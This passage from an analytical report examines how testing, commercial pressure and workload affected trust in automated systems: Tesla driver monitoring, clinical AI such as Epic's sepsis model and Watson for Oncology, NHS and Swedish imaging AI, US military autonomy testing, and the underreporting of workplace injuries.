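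The best evidence that this motive affects monitoring comes from Musk. At Tesla's shareholder meeting in November 2025, he said that the company was almost comfortable with letting people text while the car drove, and that this was what people really wanted to do. He promised to look at the safety data first. A month later he said on X that the latest version of Full Self-Driving would allow texting, depending on the surrounding traffic. Tesla was therefore relaxing its checks on drivers' attention while still telling them that they had to supervise the car. Without a fair comparison, public data can't show whether the software had become good enough to justify this.

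Customer demand is not a trust target, though, and nobody has published a record of a carmaker loosening its monitoring to meet a sales goal or a date. Some carmakers tightened it. Tesla shortened the time before Autopilot's first warning in September 2016, a few months after Williston, and Ford adopted a camera when the United States didn't require one. The evidence that commercial pressure weakened monitoring is therefore limited to motive, misleading names and Musk's remarks. There is more direct evidence for habituation, which researchers have observed on video, and for the timer settings that let drivers look away, which investigators have recovered. Carmakers' internal records of who chose those settings, and why, would be much better evidence of commercial pressure than another crash report.

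## AI in hospitals and clinics

Hospitals can check an AI tool's performance more easily than drivers can check a carmaker's safety figures, because they keep records of what happened to each patient. They can compare the tool's output with those records before asking clinicians to rely on it. Some hospitals have done this, but others learned how well a tool performed only after they had started using it.

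### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released a model that estimates each patient's sepsis risk. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, covering 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. The model had calculated a score every 15 minutes during these hospitalizations.

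| What the Michigan researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Hospitalizations with sepsis | 2,552 of 38,455 (7%) |
| Hospitalizations with an alert | 6,971 of 38,455 (18%) |
| Sepsis cases that the model caught | 843 of 2,552 (33%) |
| Alerted hospitalizations with sepsis | 843 of 6,971 (12%) |

Epic's model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. It still did better than chance, since flagging 18% of patients at random would have caught only about 18% of the cases. The model's area under the curve, the chance that a patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without, was 0.63, much worse than Epic had reported. Random scores would give 0.5.

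Part of the gap came from how each side defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but it relied on billing codes, which are a poor guide to when a patient becomes ill. A hospital that bought the model because of Epic's figure would have relied on an accurate result that didn't measure what doctors need to know.

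In the test, seven of every eight patients the model flagged didn't have sepsis, so doctors and nurses probably learned to discount its alerts, as the flight crews did with the oversensitive warning light. The test doesn't show that they trusted the model too much. Misplaced trust is easier to see in the hospitals that chose it. Sepsis guidelines strongly recommend screening patients, which gave hospitals a reason to install a screening tool, and many install such tools without testing them on their own patients.

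Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. Its area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same patients. When each version was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis, roughly double the share for the original.

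The new version still produces many false alarms. It rescores patients every 15 minutes, so one wrongly flagged patient can set off repeated alerts. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a similar contrast at another hospital system, where the area under the curve was 0.86 per hospitalization but only 0.62 per prediction. Nurses see the model's output one alert at a time, so the per-prediction figure is a better basis for their trust.

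The model also needs a different score threshold at each hospital. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied Emory's could miss many of the patients it hoped to find. This variation is the strongest argument for local testing. Yet in August 2025 Epic counted more than 100 organizations still using the original version.

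Clinicians' trust can also make a sepsis model look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if the patient showed signs of organ damage and a doctor had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. If an alert persuades a doctor to order them for a patient who doesn't need them, the alert may count as correct. Wong and colleagues raise this problem. They found that sepsis rates hadn't changed after the new version arrived, which suggests the effect was small, but the old version had already been sending alerts at all four sites.

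### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments, a much harder task than raising an alarm. IBM began selling it around 2014. STAT, a medical news site, investigated it in 2017, and Scientific American republished the article as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. By then, more than 50 hospitals had agreed to use the product, but nobody had completed an independent study or clinical trial of it.

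Most of the research that did exist measured concordance, or how often Watson agreed with a hospital's own doctors. The rate was as high as 96% for some cancers in some countries and about 33% at a hospital in Denmark, which decided not to buy Watson. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) later pooled nine such studies with 2,463 patients. It used a generous standard, counting agreement whenever the doctors' choice was among the treatments that Watson either recommended or listed for consideration. Concordance is also an odd goal, because doctors would have no use for a system that always agreed with them, and a concordance study can't show who was right when they disagreed.

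Andrew Norden, who had recently been IBM's deputy health chief for Watson, rejected the idea that IBM should have run a trial first, pointing out that nobody has run a randomized trial of parachutes. But a parachute's benefit is obvious to anyone who watches a jump. A trial is needed to detect a benefit as small as the one STAT's reporters saw at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, where Watson suggested a chemotherapy regimen that the patient's oncologists had already chosen.

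Some of the people using Watson misunderstood where its advice came from. A couple of dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York hospital, had trained it on their own treatment preferences. A doctor at Jupiter told patients they were getting "a worldwide consultation," and the head of a New Jersey hospital group described its information as global. The advice may often have been good anyway, since Sloan Kettering is a leading cancer center. But doctors who thought it reflected worldwide practice had no reason to be more careful when their patients or drug supplies differed from New York's.

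Reliance on Watson was highest where doctors were least able to check its suggestions. At a hospital in Mongolia with no cancer specialists, doctors followed them nearly 100% of the time. By the definition Taylor uses for pilots, this would count as overtrust only if the doctors did better without Watson. Generalists with little cancer training may well have done worse without it, but no one had measured how they did with or without it.

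In 2018 STAT obtained slides that Norden had presented inside IBM the previous summer. Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018) reports that the slides included customer complaints and an example in which Watson recommended a drug for a 65-year-old man with severe bleeding, despite the drug's warning against use in such patients. According to the slides, the problem came from training Watson on a small number of "synthetic" cases, or hypothetical patients (KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients* also notes this), and IBM had designed studies to produce favorable results.

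Sloan Kettering replied that the unsafe recommendations came up in system testing and didn't go to real patients, and Fortune (2018) reported that no patients were harmed. IBM said it had released 11 software updates in the past year. If Sloan Kettering is right, the testing worked as it should by finding the errors, but it was still finding them after hospitals had started to use the product. The claim about favorable studies is more damaging. It is some of the most direct evidence in these cases that a company's wish for confidence in its product distorted the testing, although the public knows of it only through reporters' accounts of the slides.

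The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62.1 million on a separate Watson project with IBM, according to The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017). CIO, a magazine for technology managers, reported that the university's audit of the project covered only purchasing and contracts, and that the auditors warned readers not to take their report as an opinion on how well the system worked. Even so, people often cite the audit as proof that Watson failed.

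The auditors found that the project had no firm end date. MD Anderson extended IBM's contract 12 times, widened the project from one type of leukemia to several and then to lung cancer, and paid contractors whether or not they had finished the agreed work. Watson also couldn't read the new records system that the hospital adopted in 2016. Doctors there told the auditors that they were impressed by the technology, according to Engadget (2017). But IBM and the university agreed that the system wasn't ready for clinical use and barred anyone from treating patients with it, so clinicians were not asked to rely on it prematurely.

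IBM discontinued Watson for Oncology in late 2020. Cancer doctors who used it had rarely changed a treatment because of it, according to MM+M, a medical marketing magazine. IBM's advertising evidently did more to sell the product to hospitals than to convince oncologists to follow its recommendations.

### Sepsis Watch

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina built its own sepsis tool, Sepsis Watch, and planned from the start who would respond to it. Developers trained the model on 42,000 past hospital stays to predict whether a patient would develop sepsis within four hours. Meanwhile, a team of clinicians, administrators and data scientists worked out how staff would act on the predictions, according to *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, a study of the rollout.

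Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020), in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, describe how Duke introduced its sepsis model. During a six-month pilot, an average of 14 patients a day met the criteria for sepsis and another 7 were at high risk, about 21 in total. Epic's model flagged about 22 patients a day at Michigan, but fewer than three of them had sepsis. The comparison makes Duke's results look somewhat better than they are, because Duke's definition of sepsis is so broad that it covers over 20% of adults admitted through the emergency department.

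Duke also had nurses relay the alerts to doctors, an arrangement Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied in *Repairing Innovation* (2020). Nurses on the rapid response team watched the Sepsis Watch screen, looked up the patients it flagged and telephoned the emergency physicians. These calls were awkward because a nurse in another part of the hospital was telling a doctor about the doctor's own patient. The nurses learned when to call and how to phrase the warning so that busy physicians would listen.

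The physicians were therefore relying on a nurse's judgment as well as a score, and they could ask her questions. This probably made their trust better calibrated, but it also means a hospital couldn't get the same results by installing the software alone. A manager who counted only logins and alerts would miss the nurses' work and might cut it to save money.

Sepsis Watch is a good example of how to introduce a tool, but the evidence that it benefited patients is weak. A later review, *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, credits the pilot with improving care, but the figures it quotes for prompt antibiotics (62%) and blood cultures (90%) are from before the system was introduced. Elish's and Sendak's accounts also aren't independent, because Elish was one of Sendak's co-authors.

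### Mammography in Sweden

The best evidence on any of these tools comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast cancer screening with or without AI. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that in the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk and sent those with low or intermediate scores to one radiologist and those with high scores to two. The software also advised the radiologists on the images.

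Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% less reading, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper. False alarms did not rise significantly. But finding more cancers doesn't prove that a screening program works better, because some of the extra ones might never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also tracked how many of the women developed interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings and which screening may have missed.

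Gommers and colleagues (January 2026) published the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers designed the trial to show that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse on this measure, and it did.

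The Swedish trial's results don't show whether radiologists trusted the software the right amount. A radiologist reading alone presumably knew that the software had rated the image as lower risk and may have looked less carefully. Laboratory studies have found that radiologists can follow wrong suggestions. Any complacency in the trial, though, didn't cancel out the benefit.

Hospitals can also prevent this kind of influence by hiding the AI's result. In another screening study, ScreenTrustCAD, the software acted as an independent third reader, and the radiologists didn't see its opinion when forming theirs. The drawback is that hiding the result doesn't reduce the amount of reading they have to do.

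### Colonoscopy without the AI

A trial that compares clinicians with and without AI provides little evidence of how they would perform if the AI were switched off after months of use. Budzyń and colleagues studied this in 2025 at four Polish centers that had introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. They measured how often doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in colonoscopies done without the software.

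Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 of these procedures (28.4%) in the three months before the software arrived, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. The 19 doctors were all experienced specialists, so inexperience can't explain the drop. Its 95% confidence interval is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be trivial or very serious.

The study's design does not rule out other explanations for the drop. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, notes that the researchers didn't assign procedures at random and that the two periods might have differed in season or in the kinds of patients treated. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for some differences between patients, but they could adjust only for what they had recorded. The review's search found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skill this way.

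If the effect is real, its cause is still uncertain. Doctors might have grown used to waiting for the software to point things out, which would resemble complacency, or they might have changed where they looked. Budzyń and colleagues measured detection rather than trust. Their result gives hospitals a reason to keep checking unassisted performance, which would be easy because centers that use the software still perform some procedures without it.

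### A timetable for chest scans

The NHS in England set a much tighter timetable than any of these hospitals. In July 2023 it launched the AI Diagnostic Fund, which gave £21 million to 12 regional imaging networks so that 66 hospital trusts could use AI on chest X-rays and CT scans. The NHS expected the networks to sign contracts by November and the first hospitals to start using the tools in December.

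Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025), in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, followed ten of the networks. They interviewed 51 people, observed 57 meetings and other activities, and read 166 documents. In the three networks they studied most closely, contracts took until March, May and September 2024. The first hospitals anywhere in the program began using the tools in May 2024. The tools were running in 24 of the 66 trusts by November 2024 and in 43 by June 2025.

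The program's schedule slipped, but its checks largely survived the deadline pressure, probably because the people who set the date had no power to sign off for each hospital. Ramsay and colleagues report that each trust insisted on its own safety and data protection approvals, even when a neighboring trust had already approved the same product. Project teams tested the software on old scans and ran it in "shadow mode," in which it processes new scans without affecting care. Losing bidders also challenged the networks' decisions, which added to the delay.

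Some of the checks may still have been weak. Several members of the panels that chose the products said suppliers had sent too much technical material to judge properly, and some doubted they could tell the bids apart. The panels didn't routinely see the products working on their own hospitals' systems, though panel members thought this would have helped.

In the training the researchers observed, suppliers told staff to finish their own reading before looking at the AI's, and said that the staff's interpretation took precedence. They also showed staff a bar indicating how confident the software was. These instructions are sensible, but the training didn't address senior clinicians' worries about who would be accountable if a condition was missed. Suppliers taught a few "super users," who would then teach their colleagues. This saves time, but it makes suppliers the main source of what staff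 learn about the product's mistakes.

The program's aims also conflict with its safeguards. The NHS wanted AI to ease the workload, but a radiologist who has to read every scan before seeing the AI's answer saves no reading time, although the software can still move urgent scans up the queue. A tired radiologist with a long list has a reason to look at the AI's answer first. Nobody yet knows how often this happens, because the delays meant Ramsay and colleagues finished before they could study everyday use.

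To receive funds from the program, networks had to supply data on their services from before the AI arrived. They then had to report every six months. A baseline makes it possible to discover that a tool hasn't helped. If the NHS had paid for high usage, the funding could have created a trust target. Seven networks struggled to produce the baseline figures quickly, which suggests that hospitals under more time pressure would be tempted to skip them.

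### The cost of ignoring good advice

Trusting a tool too little can also cause harm. According to *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy*, doctors who see colonoscopy software make mistakes or raise too many alerts may become reluctant to act on it even when it is right. Judging by the Swedish results, if radiologists there had refused to use the software, they would have found about 140 fewer cancers per 100,000 women screened and had far more images to read.

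Too little trust is harder to define for sepsis alerts. Even the original Epic model flagged 183 patients with sepsis at Michigan who hadn't received antibiotics in time, so a doctor who ignored every alert would have lost the chance to help them. But there was only one such patient for every 38 hospitalizations with an alert. Whether all 38 were worth following up depends on how long that would have taken and what else the staff had to do. A nurse might reasonably check them all on a quiet ward but not while caring for several very sick patients.

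Staff lose more by ignoring alerts from the second version. When it correctly flagged a patient, it typically did so between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, depending on the hospital. Staff who spent years with the old model may have a low opinion of the new one too, and so lose some of those hours. In the experiments by Rittenberg and colleagues, people's trust did not recover when an unreliable aid improved. A campaign to raise trust in the new version could therefore help, provided it included local figures on how often the alerts are right.

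### Pressure, testing or workload

Weak testing best explains what went wrong with the Epic model. The Michigan researchers found the problem with less than a year of ordinary hospital records, so other hospitals could have found it too. Pressure to screen for sepsis helps explain why hospitals wanted a model, but they could have met the guidelines with a different model or a better setting for this one.

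For Watson for Oncology, commercial pressure is the better explanation. STAT's interviews suggested that IBM rushed the product out to reverse a revenue decline that had lasted 21 quarters. Because IBM needed sales, it had good reason to avoid a trial that might show little benefit, so the pressure probably caused the weak testing. The evidence comes from interviews and leaked slides, and it concerns pressure to sell rather than a deadline for winning doctors' trust. At MD Anderson, shifting goals and loose contracts explain most of the waste.

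Workload explains the NHS program better than the other two explanations. The timetable was rapid because services were overstretched, and the overstretched staff then had no time to meet it. In Sweden, AI appealed partly because it could save radiologists' time, but a randomized trial came before any decision to rely on the software. None of the three explanations fits the Polish colonoscopy results well. If those doctors did lose some skill, getting used to the software would be enough to cause the loss.

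The NHS program could still provide a better test of the effect of deadlines, because its hospitals started using similar tools at different times. *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics* sets out the next evaluation, which covers staff experience and the tools' effects on care. If the hospitals that started earliest trained fewer people or missed more of the software's errors than those that took longer, that would suggest hurrying did harm.

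## Testing of military autonomy under accelerated schedules

When the NHS hurried to put AI into chest scanning, each hospital trust could still refuse to approve the software. The US military has a similar check in DOT&E, the Pentagon office that criticized Patriot training. DOT&E must approve the plans for operational tests of major weapons, and it tells Congress whether the weapons work. Since May 2025 the Pentagon has cut the office's civilian staff by more than half while pressing to field weapons faster.

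A program manager usually wants a weapon to pass its tests on time, so Congress assigned people outside the program to judge the results. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes testing as a way to find where a weapon performs well and where it has deficiencies. Engineers can then fix the deficiencies before fielding, and troops can plan around any that remain. Operators need the same information to calibrate their trust, because a pilot who hears only that an uncrewed jet passed its tests doesn't learn when to watch it closely.

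### Testing in sequence and in parallel

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programs for Congress. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) distinguishes developmental testing, in which contractors and the government look for problems with a design, from operational testing, in which the government judges whether the weapon works in realistic conditions. Traditionally, operational testing starts after engineers have settled the design and built the first few production models. This gives testers a finished product to judge, but they may find a basic flaw only when it is expensive to fix. Air Force officials told GAO that testers historically didn't share their findings until they signed the final report, which delayed repairs.

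In parallel testing, operational testers and users take part while engineers are still changing the design, and everyone shares data. GAO recommends this approach and found that the Pentagon's policies for its most expensive programs largely left it out. DOT&E also wants to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the divisions between contractor, developmental and operational testing. Parallel testing therefore has support from people who don't want less testing.

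The main difficulty is that the system keeps changing while people test it. Suppose an uncrewed jet completes $n$ flights without a failure. Testers can then be 95% confident that its failure rate in those conditions is below

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

After 300 flights with the same software, this limit is 1%. If those flights were split evenly among ten successive versions, the final version's 30 flights would support a limit of 9.5%. Earlier flights still count as evidence about the parts that didn't change, so the uncertainty is somewhere in between. A program can reduce it by freezing the software near the end and testing that version thoroughly, but managers may be tempted to shorten this step when a deadline is close.

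Early testing can also leave testers without enough data. DOT&E published 28 evaluations in fiscal year 2025, and in 10 of them it couldn't make a full assessment from early fielding and early tests. It judged the effectiveness of 11 systems and found four (36%) effective, compared with 53% over the previous nine years. With so few systems, the drop could easily be chance. The share of tests that DOT&E considered adequate was about the same as before, so these figures don't show that haste had already made testing worse.

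### Cuts to the test office

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to drop any work that the law didn't require and to cut its civilian positions from 126 to 30. The office had recovered to 45 positions by September 2025, according to Military Times (2026). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 2026) reviews the effects of the order.

| | Before the cuts | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian positions | 126 | 45 |
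| Programs under oversight | 265 | 173 |
| Programs per position | 2.1 | 3.8 |

The figure in the last row is only a rough guide to workload, because the positions include administrative staff but not military officers. The figure nearly doubled even though DOT&E had taken about a third of the programs off its list. Some of those programs had finished testing, the services had canceled or merged others, and DOT&E had decided that some no longer needed oversight.

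The officers who assess individual programs told GAO that they had taken on more programs, programs in unfamiliar fields, or both. They thought this made it more likely that weapons with undocumented shortcomings would reach troops. DOT&E also lost the directorate that handled emerging technologies, and a halt to a support contract disrupted its access to test data for about two months.

The officers also worried that the services could use the middle tier of acquisition, a fast track for programs that are supposed to finish within five years, to avoid operational and live-fire tests. The fast track falls outside DOT&E's formal mandate, and in February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 fast-track programs, or 14%. Those 15 may include the largest programs, so DOT&E may oversee a larger share of the spending. But GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that 18 of the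 40 programs that entered the fast track between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technology, and independent testers would be especially useful for programs like these.

Hegseth expected the cuts to save $300 million a year. He said a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that made it harder to deploy the best weapons quickly, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. In November 2025 he argued more broadly, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Acquisition risk is roughly the chance of spending money on a weapon that performs poorly, and operational risk is the danger to troops, including from fighting without a weapon they need. He has a point, because major programs now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability. But a weapon with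 an undiscovered flaw also endangers troops, so cutting back on testing can increase both risks.

GAO reported a greater risk of undetected problems, but no confirmed case of one reaching troops. Much of its evidence comes from officers with an interest in defending their office, though the staffing figures support what they said. Hegseth's stated motives were cost and speed, and nothing in the review suggests he wanted to raise soldiers' trust in AI. The cuts still matter for trust targets, because measuring a system's performance independently is one of the main ways to keep such a target from doing harm.

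Outsiders can also see less of the office's work. On July 30, 2026, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, according to POGO, a group that campaigns for government accountability. The Pentagon called this a security measure, while POGO argues that the law requires the reports to be public. Many of the files were still online in mid-August for anyone who knew where to look.

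### Flying, buying and testing at once

The Collaborative Combat Aircraft program, whose officers promised to build pilots' trust before fielding, does much of its testing in parallel. Helfrich told the AFA symposium that the program had gone from contract to first flight in under 18 months. (The Y in the aircraft's names marks a prototype.)

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2024 | General Atomics wins a contract to build the YFQ-42A |
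| August 2025 | The YFQ-42A makes its first flight |
| October 2025 | Anduril's YFQ-44A makes its first flight |
| April 2026 | Operators fly the YFQ-44A, and a YFQ-42A crashes |
| June 2026 | The Air Force awards production contracts for both aircraft |
| September 2026 | Both have flown beside crewed fighters, but teaming trials are still ahead |
| November 2026 | First report of the aircraft flying in formation and practicing air combat tactics |
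| December 2026 | First report of a YFQ-42A firing a missile from its internal bay |

Jensen's Experimental Operations Unit took over the YFQ-44A for about a week in April, at a simulated forward base in California. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force's Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA* reports that unit members uploaded missions from a rugged laptop, started the automated taxi and takeoff, sent the aircraft new orders in flight, and practiced loading weapons. No engineer or test pilot controlled the flights. An Anduril executive credited the company's early work on autonomy with letting the unit operate the aircraft "with minimal testing."

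At the symposium, Jensen had said that his unit would be learning and trying out ideas "rather than worrying about validation and verification of system requirements." Verification means checking that a system does what its specification requires. An exercise might teach pilots that the jet changes course when they tell it to, while verification might mean giving it that order 200 times, including in bad weather and under jamming, and counting the failures. Pilots need to know both how to use the jet and how often it will fail. Jensen was describing only his own unit, and other testers were still doing developmental work on the aircraft, so he wasn't saying that nobody would verify the requirements.

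Helfrich defended the approach, arguing that an "85% solution" today is far better than a perfect one that never arrives (U.S. Air Force, *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*). That depends on which 15% is missing and whether operators know about it. Pilots can work around a jet's inability to land in a strong crosswind if they know about the limit. If the jet occasionally mistakes a friendly aircraft for an enemy, they will find that much harder to work around, even if they know about it.

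Helfrich also expected a production decision by the end of 2026. The Air Force made that decision on June 17, awarding both companies contracts for the first 150 aircraft, according to Shephard Media's *June drone digest* (2026). In *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, the U.S. Air Force said this was four months ahead of schedule and that both aircraft "meet rigorous mission requirements." Ryan (2026) reported in *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production* that Anduril had completed its first production-line aircraft by the end of July.

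The aircraft still had to show that they could do their main job, fighting alongside crewed jets. By February, an F-22 pilot had directed a stand-in drone. In September, Newdick (2026), in *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*, reported that Anduril was still working toward a true teaming demonstration. Trevithick (2026), in *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters*, reported much the same about its competitor, General Atomics. The first formation flight came later still, according to Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*. In December, Stassis reported that a YFQ-42A had fired a real missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert.

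Starting production before testing ends isn't unusual. Traditional operational tests also use early production models, and Anduril's first production aircraft will support further testing. The Navy began producing an uncrewed tanker with testing due to run until late 2029, according to the policy site Legis1. But the more aircraft a service has bought, the harder it is to admit that testers have found a serious problem. Separating the software from the aircraft reduces this risk, since the Air Force can replace bad software without replacing the jets.

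Three companies are competing in six-month rounds to supply the Air Force's autonomy software, and the Air Force plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027. How much of the license fee it pays will depend partly on operators' feedback and the software's performance in combat. This gives operators real influence over software they don't like. It also gives suppliers a reason to seek operators' approval, which they could win with a convenient display or with better tactics. Basing more of the fee on results in difficult conditions chosen by independent testers would make it harder to earn money with a convenient display.

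DOT&E's report for fiscal year 2025 has no entry for these aircraft among its Air Force programs. The omission isn't surprising, since the fiscal year ended only weeks after the YFQ-42A first flew. An independent evaluation may still come before fielding, and it would be far more useful to squadron pilots if it covered the software they will use.

### The loss of a YFQ-42A

On April 6, 2026, in about the same week that operators were flying the YFQ-44A, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics blamed the crash on an autopilot miscalculation of the aircraft's weight and center of gravity (*YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing*, 2026). An autopilot needs both figures to predict how the aircraft will respond to its controls. For example, if the center of gravity is farther back than the autopilot assumes, the same control movement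 will pitch the nose more sharply. The company didn't say how the error arose or why earlier checks had missed it.

General Atomics stopped flying the aircraft but continued ground testing. It reviewed the accident with the Air Force and changed the software, and technical authorities approved the changes. On May 21, about six weeks after the crash, the company announced that the YFQ-42A was flying again. The production contracts followed less than four weeks later, and the Air Force didn't mention the loss in its announcement of them.

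The accident doesn't show whether pressure to build trust affected the program. Prototypes also crash in programs that have plenty of time, and a wrong figure for weight could come from a rushed check or from an ordinary mistake. The pause suggests the schedule didn't override every safety concern, but even a program under heavy pressure would probably stop flying after losing an aircraft. Records from before the crash would be more informative, especially if they showed that someone had shortened a check or ignored a warning to fly on a particular day.

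The crash is more useful as a warning about what pilots can infer from practice. The miscalculation was in the autopilot, which handles the basic flying that pilots might reasonably expect to be the most dependable part. A jet's weight and center of gravity also change as it burns fuel and fires missiles, so flights with one load are weaker evidence about flights with another.

### Drone boats off California

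In July 2025 the Navy held a test off California to showcase the Pentagon's leading autonomous drone boats. One boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software fault, another hit the stalled boat's side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision and reported it in August. A few weeks before the collision, in a separate test, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers pulled him out, and he declined medical attention.

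A person with direct knowledge of both accidents told Reuters that software failures and human error together caused them. Among other problems, the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software failed to communicate. Such faults may not appear until engineers run the parts together, which is a good reason to do so early. The Collaborative Combat Aircraft program also buys its aircraft and mission software from different companies, though the Air Force requires every supplier to follow a common technical standard.

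The Navy was in a hurry. BlackSea, which made one of the boats in the collision, was already building dozens of its boats a month. In April, months before the accidents, the Navy unit that buys the boats publicized a successful demonstration of the software that controls them, calling it "a major step forward." When an event is both a test and a showcase, its organizers have a reason to avoid conditions in which the boats might fail, even though a good test would include them.

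The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit responded to these boats' failures by indefinitely pausing a contract worth close to $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers. L3Harris stood by the safety of its product. The Pentagon described its testing as a "competitive and iterative approach, between operators and industry." The accidents are as consistent with that description as with haste. Reuters found no target for sailors' trust, and its sources didn't say that anyone had skipped a test to meet a deadline.

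### What operators gain from flying early

Bringing operators in early can improve calibration because they see a system fail before they depend on it. In the life-support experiments, people who had seen the aid make a mistake were less likely to follow its next one. General Dale White argued at the February symposium that early flights also give the aircraft's buyers a better idea of each design's weaknesses, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Engineers can then fix faults before building them into a whole fleet.

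Operators also notice problems that engineers might not. After early demonstrations, software engineers searched through code to work out what the aircraft had done. Jensen's unit quickly saw that this wouldn't work in a pilots' debriefing. Jensen would like to ask a language model what the aircraft did and why. This could help pilots learn the aircraft's limits, but a fluent, wrong explanation would give them false confidence. The answers would have to match the aircraft's recorded decisions, and Helfrich's team was still working out which commands and reasoning it could extract.

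Involving operators early also has drawbacks. Operators who help design a system may become attached to it, which is a reason to have someone else run the final tests. They may also form a low opinion of an early version and keep that opinion after the software improves, as happened in the experiments by Rittenberg and colleagues. Neither problem justifies keeping operators away until the end, when they could change little.

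The larger limitation is that Jensen's unit is a small group of specialists, and other pilots will use the aircraft in war. Those pilots won't have seen the early failures. Engineers may have fixed many of them by then, but the pilots will still need to know about the ones that remain and about untested conditions. To inform them, the unit could record each failure with its conditions and software version, and add the unsolved ones to squadron training.

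## Whether incidents get reported

The specialists who first fly an uncrewed jet can warn later squadrons about its failures only if someone records those failures. Drivers, surgeons and regulators also learn about most failures from other people. If many failures go unreported, even an operator who trusts a machine as much as its record warrants will trust it too much. In the earlier worked example, losing just under a third of the failure reports was enough to make an operator stop checking. Research on workplace injuries suggests that underreporting on this scale is common.

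### Injuries that workers keep to themselves

*Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*, a systematic review of 20 studies, found that between 20% and 91% of workers with a work-related injury or illness hadn't reported it to managers or a compensation program. The range is wide no doubt partly because the studies covered different jobs and ailments. Workers didn't report because they feared the consequences, found reporting a chore, didn't know how, or thought the injury was minor or part of the job.

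*Pressure to produce = pressure to reduce accident reporting?* (Probst and Graso, 2013) is the research closest to the worry about deadlines. In that study, employees who felt more pressure to produce had more accidents and reported fewer of them. A manager who relied on the reports would therefore underestimate the danger most where the pressure was greatest. The finding is a correlation, and a careless manager could cause both the pressure and the underreporting, so it doesn't prove that easing the pressure would make employees report more of their accidents.

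Probst and other colleagues had earlier compared companies by safety climate, roughly how seriously employees think their managers take safety. According to the summary in *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms*, 81% of eligible injuries went unreported where the climate was poor and 47% where it was good. That is about 19 reports per 100 injuries in the first group and 53 in the second, so a company with a poor climate could have two and a half times as many injuries as one with a good climate and still report fewer.

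The systematic review found inconsistent results on safety climate, but a 2026 survey, *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses*, supports Probst. Under-reporting was 23% less common for each standard deviation of improvement in safety climate. It was 56% more common among nurses who had only a vague idea of the reporting procedure, or none. A short form and a clear place to send it may be part of the remedy.

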